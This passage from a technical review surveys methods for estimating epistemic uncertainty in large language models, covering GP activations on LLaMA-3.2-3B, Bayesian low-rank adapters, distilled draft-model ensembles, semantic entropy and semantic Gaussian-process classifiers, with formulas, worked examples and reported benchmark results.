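The closest recent work is by Bergna and colleagues, who added GP activations to LLaMA-3.2-3B after it was trained. They ran Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103 through the model and recorded about 12 million inputs to the activation functions in each chosen block. They then clustered these inputs to get up to 100,000 inducing points. For new text, the method computes a GP variance for each activation input from the nearest inducing points. It then propagates the variances to the logits of the 512 most likely tokens and draws 512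 samples of those logits.

The test was to distinguish WikiText-103 from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, by the average epistemic uncertainty over a sequence. With more than about 1,000 inducing points, the method beat even a temperature-scaled model whose temperature was chosen to maximize its score on the test data. Rescaling the logits therefore could not have produced the result. A last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance, but its estimated curvature was close to zero, so its posterior was almost the same as its prior and it had learned almost nothing from the reference text.

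Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that OpenWebText is probably familiar to LLaMA, but their variance measures distance from the recorded Wikipedia text, not from the trillions of tokens the model was trained on. The variance is best understood as a distance score that a GP formula converts into uncertainty about the logits. It does not represent uncertainty about the activation function, which is known exactly at every input. The method keeps no covariances between neurons or between tokens, so it cannot provide a joint prediction for a whole answer.

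### What researchers use instead

Several other methods estimate a language model's uncertainty without using a GP for next-token prediction. They differ in whether they represent more than one function that the model could have learned.

| Method | What varies | Distribution over the language model's function |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace or variational adapters | Low-rank adapter weights | Yes, near one fine-tuned model |
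| Draft models | A few small models | A finite set of substitutes |
| Semantic entropy | Answers sampled from one model | No |
| GP classifier on sampled answers | The estimated link between agreement and correctness | No |

Bayesian adapters come closest to the GP ideal. The Laplace version fits a Gaussian over the adapter weights after fine-tuning, while variational versions learn the weights' means and variances during fine-tuning. Drawing one set of adapter weights and keeping it for a whole answer gives a joint prediction over the answer's tokens, which separate token variances cannot provide. But the distribution covers only what the adapters can change. If the pretrained model has learned a false fact and the fine-tuning data do not bear on it, the samples may all repeat the error.

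Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, avoid running the large model many times. They train several small draft models on separate parts of the data to imitate a large one. With $q_k$ for the drafts' token probabilities, $\bar q$ for their average and $p_T$ for the large model's average over plausible weights, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is

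$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\text{KL}[q_k\,\|\,\bar q] + \text{KL}[\bar q\,\|\,p_T]$$

The first term measures disagreement among the drafts, and the second measures how far their average is from the large model. Another small model learns to approximate $p_T$, so the method never has to average over many large models.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method reduced the error in estimating an 8-billion-parameter model's uncertainty by up to 37% compared with other methods. The reference value for that uncertainty came from adding random low-rank noise to the model's weights. The method therefore learned to predict the effects of a chosen noise distribution, which may not match the uncertainty left by the training data.

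The second term can also overstate the large model's epistemic uncertainty when a draft is weak. Suppose there are two possible tokens, two drafts give the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and every plausible version of the large model gives it 0.9. The true epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the first term adds 0.10 to the estimate and the second adds 0.15.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids counting different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If six of ten answers mean Paris, three mean Las Vegas and one means Tokyo, the entropy based on these counts is 0.90. All the answers come from one trained function, so the entropy is zero if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

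In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) use a GP to learn how agreement among sampled answers relates to correctness. They convert each answer into a vector with a separate sentence encoder and compute the matrix of inner products between the vectors. With a perfect encoder, the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix would be the sizes of the groups, here 6, 3 and 1. A GP classifier uses the eigenvalues to predict whether the answers are correct.

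The method was tested on text and image questions, mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.788, compared with 0.755 for semantic entropy and 0.751 for an entropy based on token probabilities. Its ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.200 for semantic entropy and 0.133 for the token-based entropy. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which the two entropy methods did not use in computing their scores.

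The labels also helped the classifier detect some errors that the model made consistently. In one test on CIFAR-10, a model gave the same answer at least ten times for each of 4,058 images, and the classifier gave low confidence to 304 wrong answers among these. Hoche and colleagues note that the GP's variance describes the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, not the language model's internal uncertainty.
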